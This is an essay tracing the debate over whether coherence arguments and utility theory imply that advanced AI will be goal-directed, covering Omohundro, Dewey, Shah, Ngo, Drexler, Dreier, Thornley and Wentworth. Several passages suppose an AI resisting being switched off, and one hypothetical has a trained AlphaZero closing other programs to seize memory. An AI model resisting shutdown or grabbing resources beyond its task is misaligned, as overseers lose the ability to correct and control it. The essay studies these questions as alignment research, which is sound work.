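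The defender answered by defining goals by what a system would bring about across many possible environments, including ones it never meets. This definition distinguishes the two painting machines. A third participant raised the case of an AI whose goal is encrypted and would take an enormous amount of computation to decode. The AI would work on decoding the goal and eventually follow it, but until then its behavior would not reveal the goal. The defender refused to count this as a preference for practical purposes.

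This reply is a good answer to the idea that vague goals would make an AI harmless. A capable system may still do a great deal even if nobody can state its goals. However, the definition does not imply basic drives, because a volcano that tends to build a mountain fits it but takes no steps to keep itself erupting. The machine that presses the button is more worrying because it switches methods when a better one appears. Such a machine might also find ways to stop people from switching it off.

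The defender argued that intelligent systems would resemble the button-pressing machine, because a system whose internal states do not track its surroundings will be bad at bringing about unlikely results in a wide range of environments. The defender presented this as an empirical claim about what intelligence requires, not as part of the definition. The claim is plausible, and the case for drives depends on it much more than on the new meaning of "goal". The defender also thought that few goals require great reasoning ability without also requiring a lot of material resources, but gave no evidence about how common such goals would be in systems that people actually build.

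The same defender acknowledged that people can always reinterpret apparent irrationality as evidence of more complicated preferences. For example, an AI that makes paperclips on some days of the week and destroys them on others can be described as having strange preferences that depend on the day. An observer can therefore find preferences to fit anything a system does.

### Any agent as a utility maximizer

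Daniel Dewey had already put this point in mathematical form. In *Learning What to Value* (2011), a paper for that year's AGI conference, he compared several designs for extremely intelligent agents. A reward maximizer tries to get as much reward as possible from an outside source, and Dewey argued that it would try to take control of the reward's source. An observation-utility maximizer, or O-maximizer, instead applies a utility function to the whole history of its actions and observations.

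A draft of the paper included a short proof that any agent can be written as an O-maximizer. Suppose an agent follows a policy *A*, which determines its action *y* at each step *k* from the history *h* of everything before that step:

*y*ₖ = *A*(*h*ₖ).

Now define a utility function over complete histories:

*U* = 1 if *y*ₙ = *A*(*h*ₙ) at every step *n*, and *U* = 0 otherwise.

An agent that maximizes *U* will do what *A* does at every step, because a single different action would reduce its utility from 1 to 0. For example, a program that answers "no" to every question has a utility function that gives 1 to histories in which every answer is "no" and 0 to all others. Whatever the program expects people to ask next, "no" is the only answer that can lead to a utility of 1. So the program maximizes expected utility without needing resources or plans.

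Tyler (2011), a frequent defender of the utility framework, circulated the draft in an online discussion group in April. On LessWrong, he welcomed the proof as something to show to doubters. He wrote that he had been making the same point for years whenever people dismissed the framework or said it couldn't describe humans. The claim that utility functions are universal therefore entered this debate as a defense. If the builders meant that no utility function could describe their systems, Dewey's proof refutes them. It applies to Wang's NARS and Loosemore's weak-constraint networks as much as to a chess program.

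In later LessWrong exchanges, critics objected that the proof was empty. One pointed out that Dewey's maximizer works out what the original agent would do, assigns that action a utility of 1, and then chooses it. The critic considered the last two steps irrelevant. A defender answered that without them the system would not be a utility maximizer, and the purpose of the proof was to show that a maximizer could match any agent. The defender was right about the purpose, but all the decision-making does happen in the first step, as the critic said.

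Another critic looked for a counterexample in circular preferences, such as those of a mind that chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. No three utilities for A, B and C will produce these choices. But suitable utilities are easy to find if each one is assigned to a choice together with the offer. "A when offered A or B" gets 1, "B when offered A or B" gets 0, and so on for the other two offers. The critic pointed out that this just copies the mind's decision procedure into its utility function.

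The example also shows why Dewey's proof cannot replace the theorem that Omohundro used. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which attaches utilities to outcomes, excludes circular preferences. Dewey attached utilities to histories that include the agent's own actions, so his proof excludes no behavior. A defender who relies on its universality has to accept that even the traveler who pays to go in a circle is maximizing utility.

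Dewey saw this limitation himself. He wrote in the draft that it would be convenient to show that all O-maximizers have a characteristic pattern of behavior, as he had done for reward maximizers, but he could not, because the set of O-maximizers is the same as the set of all agents. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), the alignment researcher Rohin Shah used a similar construction against the coherence argument.

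Critics were already using the universality of utility functions against the drives before 2018. In the 2011 discussion about figuring out goals, one critic argued that people do not have goals in the sense that decision theory requires. Someone who wants to make dinner, the critic said, will not murder a neighbor for ingredients, even if the cupboard is empty. A defender replied that a utility function can easily include such limits as penalties. If dinner adds 10 units of utility and murder subtracts a million, a utility maximizer will also go hungry rather than kill. The defender then cited Dewey's proof that the framework covers any agent.

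The critic answered that utility maximization also covers a leaf blowing in the wind, which maximizes the function of following the path set by the laws of physics. A theory that can explain anything makes no useful predictions. The defender said that utility maximization was a modeling tool, so its generality was an advantage. For example, someone who knows that water is optimizing for moving downhill can predict that it will soon be lower. But this prediction depends on knowing what the water is optimizing for. The critic concluded that, contrary to Omohundro, the framework predicts nothing about an AI whose goals are unknown.

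The defender then fell back on a narrower claim, that a wide range of simple goals lead to the drives. Any general claim about infinitely many possible goals requires putting them in some order, and the defender proposed starting with the simplest. Similarly, half of all integers are even if they are listed as 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, but only a third are even if the list alternates two odd numbers with one even number.

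The critic replied that humans and other existing agents do not have simple goals in this sense, and that a theory broad enough to describe them is too broad to support Omohundro's argument. The defender thought that the drives were still visible in humans, though complex values made them easier to override. Neither could establish which goals an AGI was likely to have.

Other defenders accepted that some utility functions would not produce the drives. One suggested an AI designed to turn itself off in 2100, which would have no reason to expand indefinitely. On this view, the drives appear unless designers include something to prevent them, and some are hard to prevent. The same defender challenged readers to think of a utility function that would let people turn an AI off without making it want to turn itself off. This is difficult for designers, but it concerns systems that already care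 about future outcomes, and universality gives no reason to think a given system does. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares later described the arguments of Omohundro, Bostrom and others as intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical".

### Why a program would work out its goals

The person who started the 2011 discussion asked why an AI built from "shallow insights", rather than designed around a goal, would ever make its goals explicit. The as-if reply does not answer this question, although Omohundro's prediction that a system will protect a stored utility function depends on the answer.

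One reader argued that an agent, by definition, steers future events toward its goals, and that its own future design is one of the easiest things for it to influence. If it built a successor with different goals, it would be steering events away from its own, so it needs to find out what its goals are. Someone replied that an agent might construct a successor without specifying its goals, just as a person can construct a composite number without specifying its factors. The first reader agreed that the specification need not be explicit, as long as the successor's goals are similar to the agent's. This concession gives up Omohundro's claim that such systems would make their goals explicit.

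A different answer relied on self-knowledge. To predict the results of its actions, an AI needs a model of the world that includes itself. If it prefers simple explanations, it will summarize its own behavior as the pursuit of certain goals. This is a good reason to expect a capable AI to have beliefs about its goals, but those beliefs need not affect what it tries to do. Noticing a habit of interrupting others does not give a person a reason to protect the habit. An AI made of loosely related heuristics might also conclude, correctly, that no simple goal explains its behavior.

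Some readers doubted that a generally intelligent system could lack goals. One pointed out that evolution had produced animals with narrow abilities and humans with general intelligence and goals, but nothing generally intelligent without goals. The original questioner thought that people with enough computing power could produce a "haphazardly smart jumble of wires" by simulating evolution or experimenting with copied pieces of human brains. People with lobotomies were offered as an existing example, because they could have normal IQs but showed little goal-directed behavior.

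Another reader claimed that competence and goal-directedness are the same thing, since being competent means achieving whatever the task requires. The questioner imagined an AI that saves people on Mondays and kills people on Tuesdays, and is very good at both. The reader replied that its goal would be to maximize the number of people saved on Mondays plus the number killed on Tuesdays.

As the reader noticed, describing the AI as having one combined goal has implications for how it will behave. Suppose it normally saves 10 people on Monday and kills 10 on Tuesday, for a total of 20, but could kill 25 on Tuesday if it spent Monday preparing. An AI with the combined goal would stop saving people and prepare instead. Two separate programs running on alternate days would be just as competent at their tasks but would not make this trade. Competence at many tasks is therefore weaker evidence of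 a single underlying goal than the reader supposed.

Real software gave the questioner's doubts some support. One participant noted that most systems described at major AI conferences did not organize their beliefs and values systematically. A programmer might find it easier to add a separate component that checks whether a proposed action has a certain consequence and answers yes or no. The rest of the system could use these answers without access to the standard behind them. A self-improving AI might try to look inside the component, but it would need a reason to.

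Another reply was that Omohundro was describing only successful AIs. If a system's values changed greatly each time it improved itself, it would pursue one thing after another and accomplish little. This is plausible for large, frequent changes, but slow changes would not prevent a system from completing long projects. Human goals shift over a lifetime, and people can still plan.

The questioner later discussed the problem privately with Wei Dai, another LessWrong participant, and reported their conclusion that an AI without an urge to stabilize its values could still destroy humanity, for example through great skill in a narrow field such as nanotechnology. Yudkowsky had predicted that the values of a haphazardly self-improving AI would freeze once it could improve itself reliably. The questioner now thought this would not necessarily happen, but considered the point minor because the danger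 remained. The point matters more to anyone who hopes to correct an AI after building it, since a system that never settles on a set of goals has less reason to resist having them changed.

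## The objection after 2018: maximizing some utility function rules out no behavior

In December 2018 Rohin Shah, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, objected to Yudkowsky's coherence argument on the grounds that any behavior maximizes some utility function. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, he still accepted much of the argument. He agreed that an agent that departs from expected utility theory follows a dominated strategy, and that people should not expect to notice such mistakes in a machine much smarter than they are, because the machine could notice them too.

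This suggests that people should model such a machine as an expected utility maximizer, and many people think expected utility maximizers are dangerous. Shah thought the danger came instead from what he called goal-directed behavior, a term he left to intuition and did not formally define. He claimed that a machine can fit the description of an expected utility maximizer without being goal-directed, so coherence arguments cannot show that intelligent machines will be dangerous.

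### A utility function for every policy

Shah's construction is close to the one in Dewey's proof. For any policy, he defined

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and *U*(*h*, *a*) = 0 otherwise.

The agent collects this utility at each time step. An agent that follows the policy gets 1 every time, which is the maximum, so no other policy can do better.

One of Shah's examples was a robot that constantly twitches. Suppose the robot can either twitch or stay still, and that it acts only twice. Its policy is to twitch whatever has happened before. There are four things it could do:

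| First action | Second action | Utility at step 1 | Utility at step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitch | Twitch | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Twitch | Stay still | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Stay still | Twitch | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stay still | Stay still | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Constant twitching scores highest, so the robot maximizes utility, but the same calculation would work for any other policy. This robot has eight possible policies, because it can start with either action and can respond to each in two ways. Each of the eight gets the full 2 points under the utility function built from it.

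In the comments on the post, a reader suggested that a twitching robot might still be a threat, because if it wanted to keep twitching, it might gather resources to avoid breaking down. Shah replied that he was thinking of a random number generator connected to motors. Such a robot doesn't calculate utilities or try to twitch as much as possible. If it broke down, it would just stop, and an observer could then say that it had been maximizing a function that gave a utility of 1 to breaking at exactly that moment.

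The formula needs a correction for an agent that calculates its utility, as David Krueger pointed out in a comment. Suppose a robot has three time steps and explicitly maximizes the function for constant twitching. If it twitches at the first step, it will fall off a table and be destroyed, but twitching later is safe. Twitching immediately earns a total of 1, while staying still first and then twitching twice earns 2. The robot will therefore stay still at the first step, whereas the original policy would twitch.

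Krueger's solution was to give the agent a utility of 0 at every step after it departs from the policy. A robot that starts by staying still then earns nothing, so it twitches and falls instead. Shah agreed, and said he had been assuming an agent that runs forever and never reaches a terminal state, after which nothing more can happen. Dewey's 2011 version avoided this problem because it gave utility only to complete histories in which every action matched the policy.

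### What follows from the construction

Ronny Fernandez restated Shah's argument in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (December 2019): any behavior maximizes some utility function, but not all behavior is goal-directed, so a system whose behavior maximizes some utility function is not necessarily goal-directed. Fernandez considered this technically sound but thought it missed an important connection between coherence and goals.

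The construction establishes the first premise. Shah supported the second with examples. Besides the twitching robot, he described an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with the letter A, and another that follows randomly generated instructions, one for each possible history. None of them seems to be aiming at anything. There is also no particular way to exploit them. If a trader offers the robot a series of bad deals, for example, it will twitch rather than accept them.

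These agents don't seem intelligent either, which might make them irrelevant to arguments about superintelligence. Shah answered that a machine could contain an excellent model of the world, including how to bring about many different outcomes, without using that model to choose its actions. He wholeheartedly agreed that nobody would build such a machine. But that is a fact about the people or processes that build AI, and he was arguing only that intelligence by itself does not imply goals.

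Shah explained why von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem has content even if every policy maximizes some utility function. Most of the theorem's axioms concern lotteries, while his construction starts from a known policy in a world without chance. An observer sees the agent choose one history over the others and can rank that history highest. An agent that already has preferences and is uncertain about what will happen can use the theorem to combine the two.

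Shah later supported this with a thought experiment. He argued that an AI that would be dangerous in the real world should also be dangerous in a world without chance, where it could predict everything perfectly. In that world the axioms of continuity and independence do not apply. The main remaining requirement is transitivity, and Shah found it implausible that anyone could derive a threat to humanity from that. In his view, the risk depends on which outcomes an AI ranks highly, which the theorem does not specify.

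Shah made a similar point about the warning that an AI with a slightly wrong utility function could cause a catastrophe. A utility function could give 1 to acceptable histories and 0 to all others. If someone mistakenly gave a 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe, the function would be slightly wrong but would not lead to disaster. The warning makes more sense for errors about something general, such as whether people care if their experiences reflect reality. Shah thought that functions with errors of that kind belonged to a special group that would all produce goal-directed behavior.

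The post does not claim that advanced AI will be safe. Shah expected a system that maximizes an explicitly represented utility function to be goal-directed most of the time. A system can only represent a fairly simple function, and he thought simple functions were particularly likely to produce goals. This is reasonable, although he did not prove it. His next post discussed a separate argument, that people might deliberately build goal-directed AI. He suggested that researchers could try to build AI systems that fit the description of a utility maximizer but don't pursue goals.

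### Omohundro's starting point

Shah did not think his objection refuted Omohundro. He pointed out that *The Basic AI Drives* counts a system as an artificial intelligence only if it has goals. On Shah's reading, Omohundro assumes that a system is goal-directed and concludes that it will turn its goals into a utility function, maximize that function and protect it from changes. Coherence arguments cannot justify the assumption, because they show only that a system maximizes some utility function, which might be the twitching robot's.

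This is a fair reading of Omohundro, and it clarifies what the critics of 2011 were arguing about. They were right that the fact that any behavior maximizes some utility function gives no reason to expect drives in an AI whose goals are unknown. But Omohundro did not derive the drives from that fact. His argument still applies to a chess robot that plans ahead to win more games, but not to a robot that twitches.

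### Ngo: the same situation never happens twice

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, took up the disagreement between Shah and Yudkowsky in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (February 2019). He concluded that Shah was broadly correct, but saw the problem as a mismatch between the theorem and the prediction. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms concern an agent's preferences at a single moment, including preferences between lotteries it will never face, while Yudkowsky was predicting what people will see an agent do over time. To connect the two, someone has to define what it means for a series of actions to be coherent.

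Ngo tried two definitions. Under the first, outcomes are entire histories of the universe, and no series of actions can be incoherent, for the reason Shah gave. Under the second, outcomes are states of the world at one moment. Each state has a fixed value, and its total value also includes whatever the agent can expect to gain by acting well from then on. A coherent agent always chooses the action with the highest expected total value.

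This definition does rule out some behavior. In Ngo's version of the taxi example, the traveler could stay in San Francisco but pays $50 for each leg of a trip to San Jose, Berkeley, and back. His choices imply that San Jose is worth over $50 more to him than San Francisco, that Berkeley is worth over $50 more than San Jose, and that San Francisco is worth over $50 more than Berkeley. San Francisco would therefore have to be worth over $150 more than itself, which is impossible.

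However, Ngo noticed that the traveler never returns to the same state. After the trip he is slightly older, has new memories and may be sunburned. If being in San Francisco then counts as a different state from being there before the trip, it can be worth $150 more to him, and the contradiction disappears. An agent making any series of choices likewise never returns to the same state, because its memories will have changed. Ngo acknowledged that people normally ignore such details. It is natural to call someone inconsistent for refusing an ice cream and accepting the same offer a second later, but an agent can care a great deal about whether it has already refused once without violating any theorem.

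The definition also excludes some sensible goals. Ngo gave the example of an author who wants at least one person to read their book every year for the next thousand years. The state of the world at any one moment may not show whether this has happened, since records can disappear or be false. Shah suggested to him a musician who wants to play a whole song, and would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest.

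Ngo thought that Yudkowsky's claim would be meaningful only if one grouped states by the features people consider important, and that the formal arguments do not justify any particular grouping. He preferred to stop using coherence to predict behavior and to use Shah's openly subjective notion of goal-directedness instead. He later added that he was no longer confident his two definitions were useful, though he stood by the post's overall argument.

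His point about memories and sunburn shows that the theorem alone cannot prove the traveler incoherent. The point is weaker as a reason to expect strange behavior from AI, because an engineer who finds a delivery robot driving in circles will fix it without asking whether the robot values the round trip.

### Drexler: useful systems that satisfy the axioms trivially

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that people could get the benefits of superintelligent AI from a collection of services, such as translation and engineering design, without a single agent that pursued its own plans for the world. An opponent might reply that highly capable services would have to be rational, and therefore utility maximizers. Drexler answered that an agent violates the axioms of rationality only if its choices are incompatible with every possible utility function, which is very easy to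 avoid.

He gave three examples. An agent that takes no actions makes no inconsistent choices, and neither does an agent that acts only once. An agent indifferent between all outcomes also satisfies the axioms. If apples, bananas and cherries all have a utility of 5, the agent maximizes its utility whichever fruit it takes. Unlike Shah's construction, this does not require utilities for histories. Even the traveler in the taxi fits the axioms if he is indifferent to both money and where he is, but that description does not help predict where he will go next.

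Drexler's main contribution was to describe useful systems that satisfy the axioms in this trivial way. Greater knowledge and reasoning ability would improve a translation program's output, but on his account running the program cannot violate the axioms, however intelligent it becomes. A car could use a superintelligent model to predict which steering decisions people would approve of, and still only drive its user to the chosen destination. These examples are more persuasive than a twitching robot because companies have good reasons to build such systems.

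They do depend on treating each use of a program as a separate choice. Suppose a shopping program compares two products at a time and recommends A over B, B over C, and C over A. No single recommendation is inconsistent, but a customer who keeps paying to exchange products on the program's advice will lose money, which gives the company a reason to correct it. Making the recommendations consistent would still not give the program any goal in the wider world.

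Drexler added that a system of rational agents need not maximize any utility function, because its members can compete or criticize one another's proposals. He did not consider such systems automatically safe, because people could combine services into a dangerous agent, or one could emerge unintentionally.

Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) treats Shah, Ngo and Drexler as representatives of one line of thought. All three agree that satisfying the axioms does not make a system goal-directed, but for different reasons. Shah showed that a utility function exists for any policy. Ngo questioned whether anyone can apply the axioms to observed behavior, and Drexler showed that systems worth building can satisfy the axioms without pursuing anything beyond their immediate tasks.

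### Describing the options more finely

Philosophers had discussed the same problem in the 1990s. Shah later commented on his own post that he had since read James Dreier's paper *Rational preference* (1996), that it contained basically all of the post's technical content, and that he recommended it as a more thorough treatment. Dreier asked whether decision theory could serve as an account of practical rationality, and much of the debate concerned an example from the philosopher John Broome.

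*Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović 2024) retells Broome's example of a man named Maurice. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home when he could go mountaineering would be cowardly. His preferences are circular, yet he seems to have good reasons for them.

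The usual solution is to describe his options in more detail. Staying at home is pleasant if Maurice has turned down Rome, but cowardly if he has turned down the mountains. If these count as different outcomes, he can rank the pleasant stay above Rome, Rome above mountaineering, and mountaineering above the cowardly stay, so his preferences no longer run in a circle.

But the same method can make anyone's preferences consistent. Filipović imagines an investor called Herb, who cares only about his returns but prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. He looks irrational because his preferences form a cycle. But if "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" count as different outcomes, his preferences form a consistent ranking too. If outcomes can be distinguished this way, transitivity excludes no preferences. Shah's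 construction goes further, distinguishing each option by everything that has happened before it.

In a passage that Shah quoted, Dreier described someone who chooses X over Y, later chooses Y over Z, and finally chooses Z over X. These choices do not prove that her preferences are circular, because the Y she turned down was offered at a different time and against a different alternative than the Y she chose. Ngo made the same point 23 years later with the traveler who returns to San Francisco older and sunburned.

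Dreier also thought it misleading to say that decision theory tells people to maximize expected utility. If their preferences break the axioms, they have no utility function to maximize. If they obey the axioms, they already prefer whatever has the highest expected utility, so the advice is unnecessary.

Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, used the problem against a view he traced to David Hume. A moderate Humean holds that no single preference is irrational but that some combinations of preferences are. If people can describe their options as finely as they like, every combination becomes acceptable and the view is no longer moderate. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, explains Broome's solution, which is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of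 them. Avoiding cowardice might be a good enough reason to distinguish two ways of staying at home, but Herb has no comparable reason to distinguish two ways of owning Fiat shares.

It is hard to say in general which reasons are good enough. In a variation of the example, Maurice would stay home and watch a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to visit some. Filipović argues that we can't decide whether this feeling justifies a distinction unless we already know which preferences are rational. He suggests that we stop redescribing the options and accept that transitivity is required in some areas of life but not in others.

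Dreier wanted to keep the moderate view, so he looked for evidence in Maurice's other preferences. Maurice can imagine comparing mountaineering with the pleasant kind of staying at home, in which he has turned down only Rome. He could never face this choice in reality, because staying at home would be cowardly if mountaineering were on offer. But if he would prefer the pleasant stay at home, he does care about the difference between the two kinds of staying at home and isn't just making excuses for a circular preference. Mamou objects that people with equally good reasons can fail this test. A woman might love skiing, love Rome even more, and still stay at home when the alternative is Rome, because being in Italy would make her homesick. Her circular preferences seem reasonable too, but nothing in her story implies that she would pass Dreier's test.

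Both solutions require more than a record of what the person chose. Broome relies on a standard for deciding which differences are worth caring about, and Dreier on how the person would compare options they will never choose between. Similarly, anyone who wants to predict an AI's behavior from coherence has to add an assumption about which differences between outcomes the AI will care about, and defend that assumption separately.

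### Reviews on the forum

LessWrong members reviewed the best posts of 2018 about a year later, and *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* was among the candidates. The reviewers generally accepted its central argument but disagreed about its importance.

A colleague who reviewed Shah's piece wrote that its main point was true and proven, but that its title was arguably less so. The colleague argued that coherence includes not handing over unlimited money for nothing, and that this implies some degree of goal-direction. Shah replied that no theorem forbids handing over the money, since a person might give everything to someone they trusted to spend it better, or whose happiness they valued. The colleague's example therefore depends on an assumption about what the agent wants, which Shah thought the theorems left out.

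Another reviewer agreed with the logic but thought Shah had misread Yudkowsky. The reviewer took Yudkowsky to be claiming that if an agent is goal-directed, it must be an expected utility maximizer, so expected utility is the right mathematics for studying such agents. Shah had refuted the converse, that an expected utility maximizer must be goal-directed. The reviewer's interpretation fits Yudkowsky's examples well, since the taxi passenger and the hospital administrator both want something from the start.

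Shah answered that it hardly mattered whether Yudkowsky had made the stronger claim, because readers came away believing it. He said a post like his would have been extremely useful to him about a year before he wrote it. He stressed that he was not calling the arguments for AI risk wrong, only saying that they rested on intuitions rather than theorems. If the reviewer was right about Yudkowsky, then Shah and Yudkowsky agreed that coherence does not show that an AI will have goals.

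They mainly disagreed about whether researchers should try to do without goal-directed AI. The reviewer thought that protecting the world from dangerous AI systems would require sophisticated long-term plans, and that making such plans is almost by definition goal-directed. Shah offered Google Maps as a counterexample, since it plans routes for people without seeking power or resources. The reviewer considered this irrelevant because Google Maps works only with the model of the world it was given, while a generally intelligent planner would build its own and discover how useful power and resources are. The reviewer also saw little difference between an AI carrying out its own plan and a person blindly following a plan they cannot understand.

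The second point is a serious problem for anyone who wants an AI to make plans and leave people to carry them out. The first is less conclusive, because a planner may discover that money would help with almost anything and still not try to get any, just as a travel agent can know how to reach Peru without wanting to go.

During this exchange Shah said that when he wrote the post, he had not thought that simply applying deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards, would lead to AGI. He now found this more plausible, and so thought it more likely that powerful AI systems would be goal-directed. He still did not think it was clear that such training would have this result. Readers were still debating the post in 2026, though by then they were discussing how training affects wasteful behavior.

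### Links with the earlier dispute

Shah credited the construction to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a paper that Krueger had co-written and that had appeared the month before. He said he thought he had seen it elsewhere too, but couldn't remember where.

The paper proposes training a model to predict which behavior a user would approve of, and then using its predictions as rewards for an AI. It argues that this could work in principle as long as the set of histories in which the AI behaves as the user intends is not empty. A suitable reward function then exists, because the function can reward the AI every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to that set. The paper warns that a real reward model might be unable to represent this function, or to learn it from a reasonable amount of data.

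The same mathematical idea served three purposes. Dewey used it to show that his framework covered every agent, the 2018 paper used it to argue that rewards could produce any desired behavior, and Shah used it to show that maximizing utility implies very little about what an agent will do. These uses are compatible. Because the framework can describe both safe and dangerous behavior, it cannot by itself predict either.

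Shah may have first seen the construction in Dewey's work. His post cites *Learning What to Value*, the paper whose draft contained Dewey's proof, but for its solution to a different problem, the risk that a reward maximizer would seize control of the source of its reward. As Shah reported it, the solution is to have the AI judge any change to itself by the standards it has before the change. Shah therefore knew of the paper, but it may not be the source he had forgotten. The construction is also simple enough for several people to think of independently.

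There is less evidence of a connection with the AGI builders. Shah's post does not mention Loosemore, Goertzel or Wang, or discuss whether real designs contain utility functions. Omohundro is the clearest link between the two debates, because the builders and Shah were both responding to arguments he helped start.

Some of the earlier objections returned in the discussion of Shah's post. One reader observed that chess and Go programs had become superhuman without ever trying to shut down other programs to get more computing power. A critic had said much the same of chess programs in 2011. Another reader replied with an imaginary case based on AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. In this case, AlphaZero searches so many positions early in a game that the computer runs out of memory, and the operating system closes other programs to free some up. AlphaZero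 could then search more deeply and win more often, so training might teach it to shut down other programs without its knowing that they exist.

The builders' objection also persisted in its original form. In a later LessWrong discussion of Loosemore's quarrel with Yudkowsky, a commenter complained that Yudkowsky's arguments depended on a "Ubiquitous Utility Function", stored in a separate part of every AI. The commenter said actual AI researchers did not believe in this, because only a few designs had one.

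Another participant replied that the arguments did not need a separate component. In the well-known story of an AI that makes far too many paperclips, a programmer might write a function that counts paperclips, or the AI's owner might ask it to put as many as possible on a desk within three hours. Shah's objection would not change either version, because the AI has a goal in both.

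## A further objection: an agent can avoid exploitation without maximizing expected utility

Shah's objection left intact the coherence argument's claim that an agent that departs from expected utility theory follows a dominated strategy. In a 2023 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that no theorem supports this claim, and that an agent can violate one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms without losing anything it values.

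The two objections are compatible, even though Shah's construction supplies a utility function for any behavior. Thornley accepted that anyone can redescribe an agent's options until its preferences satisfy the axioms, but his claim was about preferences between outcomes as people ordinarily describe them, such as owning one object or another.

### What the cited theorems assume

Thornley reconstructed the coherence argument in three steps:

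1. Coherence theorems show that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless it fits the description of an expected utility maximizer.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced artificial agents will fit the description of expected utility maximizers.

He rejected the first step. He went through the results that other writers had called coherence theorems, and found none that supported it.

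| Result | What it shows | Why it does not support the first step |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem | Preferences that obey four axioms fit a utility function | It starts from the axioms and does not mention dominated strategies |
| Savage's theorem and the Bolker-Jeffrey theorem | Preferences that obey other sets of axioms fit a utility function together with probabilities | They also start from axioms and do not mention dominated strategies |
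| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that lose money overall | They concern beliefs, not preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | It also concerns beliefs |
| The complete class theorem | A policy avoids being dominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities that rule nothing out | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

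The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky recommended to his readers, comes closest because it does mention dominance. But it assumes complete preferences, so it can't explain why an agent would have them.

Thornley traced the mistake to Omohundro's 2007 paper, which argued against circular preferences and then assumed the agent ranks every pair of options. An agent without circular preferences might still leave some pairs unranked. Thornley also found no proper argument for continuity in the paper.

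Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends all four axioms. Thornley replied that a money-pump argument is not a theorem, because it relies on assumptions about how the agent will choose. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity also assume that the agent's preferences are complete. If his argument for completeness fails, the other three axioms are unsupported too.

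One LessWrong reader objected that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. The reader preferred Yudkowsky's looser description, in which such a theorem shows that an agent that is not shooting itself in the foot in some sense can be viewed as coherent in some corresponding sense. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem would then count, and the reader thought Thornley's title, which denied that coherence theorems exist, sounded like clickbait. Thornley answered that people could use the term however they liked, but that in any sense they chose, either the theorem would not exist or it would not support the conclusion about advanced AI. The reader may be right about the term, but the coherence argument still depends on its first step.

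### Options an agent does not rank

An agent can lack a preference between two options without liking them equally, which Thornley called a preferential gap. An agent that doesn't reliably choose either option may therefore have incomplete preferences rather than be indifferent. Adding a small bonus to one option can distinguish the two cases. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot gets an eleventh. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and may still have none when the egg comes with a dollar.

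Let A be the egg, A+ the egg with a dollar, and B the album. The person prefers A+ to A but does not rank B against either. No utility function over the three fits these preferences. If unranked options had equal utility, A+ and A would both have the same utility as B, and therefore the same utility as each other, although the person prefers A+.

These preferences can lead to a loss. The person starts with A+, trades it for B, and later trades B for A, each time getting something they don't consider worse than what they gave up. They now have the egg without the dollar, when they could have kept both. Unlike the agent with circular preferences over fruit, this person never preferred making either trade to refusing it, and refusing would have been just as acceptable each time.

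Thornley therefore proposed that an agent should never choose anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, the person may not accept the egg alone, so they keep the album. They don't consider the album worse than what they started with, and the trader has gained nothing at their expense.

The rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which offers are coming, and can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down A+ and must now choose between X and Y. The rule would conflict with its preferences if it excluded X for being worse than A+ while the agent liked Y even less than X. But then Y would also be worse than A+, so an agent that foresaw this choice would have kept A+ rather than give it up for two worse options.

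An agent with circular preferences can also stick to a plan, but Gustafsson noted that it must then refuse a trade it strictly prefers. Thornley's agent only has to break ties in a certain way. This is a good answer to the claim that unranked options lead to exploitation, at least when the agent knows what it will be offered.

### Whether agents would fill the gaps

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, once held a view close to Thornley's. He had argued that a market of utility-maximizing traders can be impossible to exploit even if the market itself doesn't maximize a utility function. Nate Soares persuaded him that this was wrong, and Wentworth and David Lorell explained why in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023).

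Their reason for writing was Thornley's proposal for making AI systems that let people shut them down. Thornley wanted a system with no preference between futures in which someone presses a shutdown button and futures in which nobody does, so that it would not spend resources on influencing the button. Indifference would not be enough, because a system indifferent between A and B would prefer B with a small bonus to A, and would spend resources to make that improved B more likely. A system with a preferential gap between A and B could still have no preference after the bonus was added, and so could decline to spend them.

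Wentworth and Lorell's example is about the two of them sharing a pizza, with these utilities:

| Topping | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David trade their pizza only if both prefer the new one. They both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but as a pair they don't rank anchovy against either. If they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John vetoes the trade. If they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David vetoes it. They can therefore miss a chance to get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, even though both would like the result.

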